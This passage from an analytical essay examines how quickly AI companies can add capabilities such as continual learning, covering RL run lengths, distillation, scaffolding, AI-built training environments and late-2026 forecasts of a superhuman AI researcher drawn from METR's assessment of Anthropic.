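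Tasks are also getting longer. In Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Greenblatt says that RL on somewhat longer tasks might lengthen training runs because each step takes more time. He gives no figure and did not expect this in the short term. If anything, he expected runs to get shorter, because a company can't apply the improvements it discovers during a long run to that run. He puts overall algorithmic progress at about 4.5-fold a year. At that rate, by the end of a three-month run its methods are 1.5 times less efficient than the newest ones, and by the end of a six-month run they are 2.1 times less efficient.

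This gives companies a strong reason to keep runs short, and they can do so when tasks take a few minutes. They may have to choose, for continual learning, between a long run and a series of jobs too short to teach the ability.

### Ways to avoid a long RL run

#### Starting from an existing base model

A company doesn't need to repeat pretraining to add an ability. Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any RL, makes it possible to compare models that start from a similar level. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, as Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, and much of the difference came from RL. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives more examples from the same index, which Anthropic compiles from many tests:

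| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4.5 | Better than o3's | 137 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o's | 149 |

The scores come from tests with different settings, and the two companies measure loss on different data, so small gaps mean little. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 is too large for these differences alone to explain.

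Anthropic released the three Sonnet models about four months apart, between June 2024 and February 2025. A full round of improvement without a better base model can therefore take about four months, unless the work on one version overlapped with the next. The RL may still use a lot of computation. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI reported using ten times as much computation for RL on o3 as on o1, and Greenblatt guesses that o3's RL used about as much as the pretraining of GPT-4. These models show that RL can add a great deal to an existing base model, though possibly not within a few days.

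#### Learning from a stronger model

If another model already has the ability, a company can record that model's successful attempts and train on them as ordinary supervised data, so even a 20-hour series doesn't delay an update. DeepSeek used this method in January 2025 to pass on its R1 model's reasoning to other models. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, while the same base model trained directly with RL solved 47.0 per cent.

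Copying a stronger model is probably the fastest route for a company that is behind its rivals. The first company to attempt continual learning has no such model, but it could ask people to supply good notes and corrections, train on the successful series that result, and use RL only for what is still missing. A company may also need to do the long training run only once, since later models can learn from the first model's recordings.

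#### Better tools around the model

Software around the model can sometimes supply an ability without any training. To help the model learn on the job, the software could store notes, search them before each task and show the model similar past mistakes. A team can change such software and test the change on the same day.

In May 2025, Greenblatt thought that tools of this kind had brought very small gains on general software work. More recent results suggest they can help a lot on some tests. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent with the standard setup and 100 per cent with one adapted to OpenAI's models. But notes can't fully replace practice. For example, a description of how to debug a large program is a poor substitute for having debugged many.

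#### Environments that AI builds

Agents that build environments can shorten the largest divisible stage of the project, but not the RL run. If they removed that stage entirely, the original team would finish in seven months instead of ten. A team already ten times as large completes the stage in less than a month at λ = 0.5, so the same agents would save it much less time.

Greenblatt doubted in 2025 that AI would suddenly become able to build good environments alone. He guessed that engineers take a few days to build a new class of environments, and that a model would need to complete 24-hour tasks at least 80 per cent of the time to do this alone. He expected models to reach that level in about three years. Companies such as DeepSeek already use agents for much of the work, which fits his expectation that AI would help gradually, well before it could do the whole job.

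#### Better methods instead of bigger runs

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives broader evidence that progress doesn't depend mainly on ever larger runs. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Anthropic later clarified that this total includes RL, according to a forum post about the statement, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

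For a large company, 10^26 operations is a modest amount of computation. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each carrying out 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, would complete them in 29 days. If a run of this size took much longer on such a cluster, something other than arithmetic would have to be slowing it down, such as long rollouts.

Kaplan's statement supports moving researchers onto a blocked capability, since people and AI agents find better algorithms, but it doesn't show that they can find them quickly. Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to find out which ideas work.

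### Two fast advances

The spread of reasoning models shows how quickly companies can copy an ability once they know it is possible. OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 about four months later, in January 2025. Anthropic followed in February, about five months after the o1 preview, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could also reason at length before answering.

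Getting the full benefit may have taken longer. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist compares each company's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. OpenAI's best models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Progress in Anthropic's best models sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speed-up was the same gain from large-scale RL, about a year later, rather than a result of AI agents helping its researchers.

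If that is correct, a company can release a first working version within months and still need another year to exploit the method fully. The data are sparse, though, and METR's investigators, who saw internal figures from Anthropic, attribute most of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The two views may be partly compatible. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025, when Anthropic's trend changed.

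Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all of its puzzles, but leading models scored under 1 per cent. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had achieved its two scores of 70.3 and 100 per cent. The test is relevant to learning on the job because a player must work out the rules of each puzzle by trying things. However, it measures learning within one puzzle, not over weeks of work.

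Neither case isolates the effect of moving staff. The companies haven't published how many people worked on each problem, when they started or what they stopped doing. DeepSeek and Anthropic may have been working on reasoning before September 2024, which would make the projects longer than the gaps between releases. They also knew that the approach worked, an advantage the first company to solve continual learning won't have.

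Other factors were improving at the same time. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Most of the advance on ARC-AGI-3 has also happened since February. Better base models, more RL, new tools and a larger team could each have contributed, and comparing the March and November scores can't separate their effects. A useful test would need two similar projects at one company, with the same chips and base model but different numbers of staff.

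### The forecasts of late 2026

Recent forecasts are mostly about automated researchers rather than people moving between teams, but they also depend on how much research speeds up when labour is added. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, gives new forecasts from the AI Futures Project. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

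Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had not reached a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher until shortly before 2029. The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which is close to 2^0.8. Their earlier model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4 per cent chance by November 2026.

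They used several methods, which give these dates for a superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend researchers' own reports of how much AI adds to their labour | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation of research tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speedup per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
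| Keep only the runs of their earlier model that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

Several of the methods use data from the same company over the same short period, so their close agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gets an even faster result from METR's findings, superintelligence within a year, but this is a simple extrapolation that assumes the acceleration compounds.

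METR's underlying estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and including models from other companies lowers it to 1.4. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computation for their experiments. Allowing for that, he puts AI's own share of the acceleration below half.

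None of these forecasts estimates the serial time of RL separately. Greenblatt's remark about longer steps comes closest, but it doesn't include a number. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but that Anthropic removed the analysis of individual bottlenecks from the public version. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that the investigators considered most informative. Outsiders therefore can't check how much time Anthropic's researchers spend waiting for RL runs.

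A doubling of the pace can't settle the matter either. In the ten-month example, the team finishes twice as fast if the divisible work goes six times as fast, and until then the four serial months are easy to overlook. Finishing 2.4 times as fast requires the divisible work to go 36 times as fast, and a speedup of more than 2.5 is impossible without shorter or fewer runs. A company that measured a twofold gain halfway through such an acceleration and extrapolated from it would wrongly expect the next doubling to be just as easy.
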